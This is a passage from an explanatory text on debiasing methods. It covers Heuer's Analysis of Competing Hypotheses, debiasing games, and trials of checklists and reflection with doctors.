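In a second experiment, Lord and his colleagues used the interview task in which people try to find out whether someone is an extrovert. Here too, students asked more balanced questions when the instructions drew their attention to the opposite possibility, but not when the instructions simply told them to be fair. The technique remains popular, and *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* recommends it to doctors who want to avoid confirmation bias.

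### Intelligence analysts and competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, gave analysts a more elaborate way of considering alternatives, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. In *Individual Reasoning*, Spellman (2011) describes Heuer's book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* as an attempt to apply the research on biases to intelligence work. She doubts that lists of fallacies are much use, because people who try to fix one error may make another. She also notes that most of these errors affect experts too and are hard to remove. Heuer's method gives analysts a procedure to follow instead of a list of errors.

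An analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then fills in each row to show which hypotheses the evidence fits. For the officer who saw trucks but no artillery, it might look like this:

| Evidence | Attack | Resupply | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks moving towards the front | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| No artillery in sight | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts |

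The trucks fit every hypothesis, so they can't help the officer choose one. The method favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, in this case resupply. Filling in the table row by row protects well against congruence bias, because she has to consider what every hypothesis predicts.

However, the table loses information. Suppose a report is 90% likely if an attack is coming and 50% likely if the enemy is only resupplying. An analyst could reasonably say it fits both. Five such independent reports would multiply the odds of an attack by 1.8⁵, or about 19, but they would have no weight in the table. Heuer's method also doesn't explicitly include base rates.

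Paul Lehner and three colleagues tested the method in 2008 on professionals, half of whom had experience of intelligence analysis. Both groups showed confirmation bias in a complex investigation, which is further evidence against Klein's claim that experienced people don't have biases at work. The method reduced the bias only in the group without intelligence experience.

In 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts who had just learned the method with others from the same cohort who had not. Both groups judged the probabilities of several hypotheses from figures that determined the right answers. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Dhami and two colleagues examined the analysts' written work and found that the trained group hadn't followed all the steps.

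A statistical correction worked much better. Mandel's team adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%, then averaged the analysts' answers. Together these steps cut the average error by 61%. Formal methods succeeded here without requiring the analysts to change how they thought. An organisation could let its analysts reason as they like and use a computer to make their probabilities consistent afterwards.

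### A game that teaches people about bias

The most promising results for general training come from video games. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested games and instructional videos about six biases, including confirmation bias. Immediately after a single session, the games had reduced the biases by at least 32% and the videos by at least 19%. At least two months later, the reductions were still at least 24% and 19%. The games may have worked better because they gave people practice and personal feedback. But the tests resembled the training, so it remained unclear whether people would use what they had learned when nothing reminded them of it.

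Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, tested debiasing training on business students in Paris. The students spent 80 to 100 minutes on a detective game about a missing neighbour, making decisions likely to reveal their biases and receiving feedback. Before or after the game, they also had to solve a business problem in class, without being told that the two were connected.

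The problem was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after a cold-weather launch in 1986. Each student led a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day, given that the engine sometimes failed. One graph showed the temperatures at races where the engine had failed, and temperature didn't seem to matter. A second graph showed the races without a failure. A student had to compare the two to see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. A student who looked only at the failures made the same mistake as the people who saved records only of the days with cloud seeding.

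Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't. The game seems to have prevented about one bad decision for every seven or eight students who played it. Those who had played more than six weeks earlier did not do significantly worse than those who had played within the past 11 days.

The researchers did not assign students to the two groups at random. Students signed up for sessions on different dates, and keener or more careful students might have chosen earlier ones. The trained group scored higher on a short test of how carefully people check their first answers, though the game itself might have caused that. To reduce the problem, Sellier and colleagues compared students who played just before the class with those who played just after it. Among the 50 who played within a day of the class, 50.0% of the trained students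 chose to race, against 85.7% of the others. This makes it less likely that early and late volunteers differed in an important way, although the groups are small.

In PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, the researchers argue that because trained students were more likely to choose the best option, the training did not make them abandon useful shortcuts. A single problem can't show this. Racing was both the tempting choice and the wrong one, so any course that made students more cautious would have looked successful. The trained students were also less confident in their decisions, whichever option they chose. A second problem, in which racing was the right choice, would show whether they had learned to tell good evidence from bad or just to distrust their first idea.

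Some of what the game teaches is also questionable as general advice. It teaches players to find out whether someone is an extrovert by asking questions that test for introversion, but as Klayman and Ha pointed out, a well-chosen question about extroversion works just as well. The game's advice on baking is better. Players learn to test whether honey made a cake turn out well by baking another without honey and keeping everything else the same, which is the comparison that people with congruence bias leave out.

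### Trials with doctors

Many hospitals already teach doctors about biases. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, describes a lecture for first-year emergency medicine residents and says the research on such training is mixed but tends to show a benefit. The research is also limited. Of the 13 papers covered in *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*, five concern cognitive bias and only one of the 13 was a randomised trial. In nursing, only five of 77 studies of bias tested a remedy, according to *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*.

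Individual trials have had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one in which mental health professionals who learned about biases made fewer mistakes in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. It also describes an experiment by Sherbino in which medical students learned to stop and check for biases but made as many mistakes as before.

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist called SLOW. Doctors and medical students used it after each case to consider whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst explanation would be. In interviews, people liked it and seemed to make safer plans. But in the randomised trial, the checklist group solved an average of 2.8 cases out of ten and the control group 3.1. The checklist group didn't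 take significantly longer, so the checklist may not have slowed them down. About three-quarters of the 300 recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers, which left too few participants to rule out a modest benefit.

A checklist can instead name particular diseases. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* describes a randomised experiment that gave some medical students a list of possible diagnoses. When the list included the correct diagnosis, they were right in about three-quarters of cases, compared with about half for students without a list. When it didn't, they did no better than the other students. The list seems to have helped by suggesting diagnoses the students had not thought of, not by changing how they reasoned.

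Deliberate reflection takes longer. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes how a doctor makes a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it and those that should be there but aren't. The doctor then does the same for other possible diagnoses. This resembles Heuer's table and is close to what Cohen recommended, because a missing finding often reveals an assumption. Two reviews, one led by Kathryn Lambe, rated it among the most successful methods. But when Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) tested short and long versions with 186 medical students, neither improved the students' accuracy (*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*).

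Reviews that combine many trials find small benefits on average. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, combined trials of reflection. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) covers tools for doctors to use at work. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, looked beyond medicine to students of all kinds. The effect sizes in the table are differences between groups, measured in standard deviations.

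| Review | Method | What improved | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Guided reflection | Diagnosis | 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.52 |
| *Effect on diagnostic accuracy* | Reasoning tools for use at work | Diagnosis | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.29 |
| Swaryandini and colleagues | Training to reduce biases | Resistance to biases | 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.39 |

An effect of 0.26 means that the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained ones. Swaryandini and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials and judged that every one had an unclear or high risk of a distorted result. They also could not tell whether the benefits lasted outside the classroom. Avoiding a bias in an exercise is easier than diagnosing a patient correctly, so the 0.26 and the 0.38 measure different kinds of success.

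### Teaching doctors about the diseases

If doctors are misled because they can't tell similar diseases apart, the obvious remedy is to teach them the differences. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, tried this with 91 residents in Brazil. Half spent two hours on diseases that cause jaundice, and the rest on diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. Both groups worked through cases by deliberate reflection, then compared their answers with tables filled in by experts and marked the distinguishing signs they had missed.

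A week later, the researchers showed each resident a case of either hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, to make that disease come easily to mind. The residents then diagnosed six new patients, three with diseases that resembled hepatitis and three with diseases that resembled inflammatory bowel disease. The table gives the residents' average accuracy, from 0 to 1, according to whether they had studied the relevant group of diseases.

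| | After recently seeing a similar disease | Without having seen one |
|---|---|---|
| Had studied that group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Had studied the other group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The recent case seems to have misled only the residents who had not studied the relevant diseases. When patients resembled the recent case, residents who had studied the diseases were right two-thirds more often than the others and wrongly gave the recent diagnosis half as often. For the other patients, studying the diseases made no clear difference.

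All the residents had practised the same method of reflection with the same kind of feedback, so any general habit of careful reasoning they learned should have helped them equally with both groups of diseases. Instead, the benefit was specific to the diseases they had studied, which supports Norman's view that knowledge matters more than general warnings about bias. It also supports Klein, because the exercise with the experts' tables closely resembles ShadowBox. But even the residents who had studied the diseases scored only 0.40 on these difficult cases, and a hospital can't give every doctor two hours on every group of similar diseases.

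### Does a successful remedy show that people were irrational?

People may have been right to use their old method even if a new one works better. The Brazilian residents improved because they learned something new. Those who mistook another disease for hepatitis may have made sensible use of what they knew, and the experiment can't rule that out. A doctor who does better after ten minutes of reflection may still be right to skip it for a patient with a common cold, because the time might do more good for somebody else.

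Remedies that add neither knowledge nor much work are harder for Cohen and Klein to explain. The students who judged the studies of capital punishment already had all the facts, and one extra question, which they could have asked themselves, stopped them from becoming more extreme. Mandel's correction, which makes a set of probabilities add up to 100%, needs no new information either. These results support the researchers who count the original judgements as errors, though they don't show that people need to replace their whole way of thinking to avoid those errors.

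The crystal ball is consistent with both accounts. Cohen took it to expose hidden assumptions, and an analyst who can list eight exceptions on request has the knowledge to question a conclusion. But the analyst who gave a probability of 1.0 may have failed to think of those exceptions rather than assumed they were false. Baron would expect this from someone who considers only one hypothesis.
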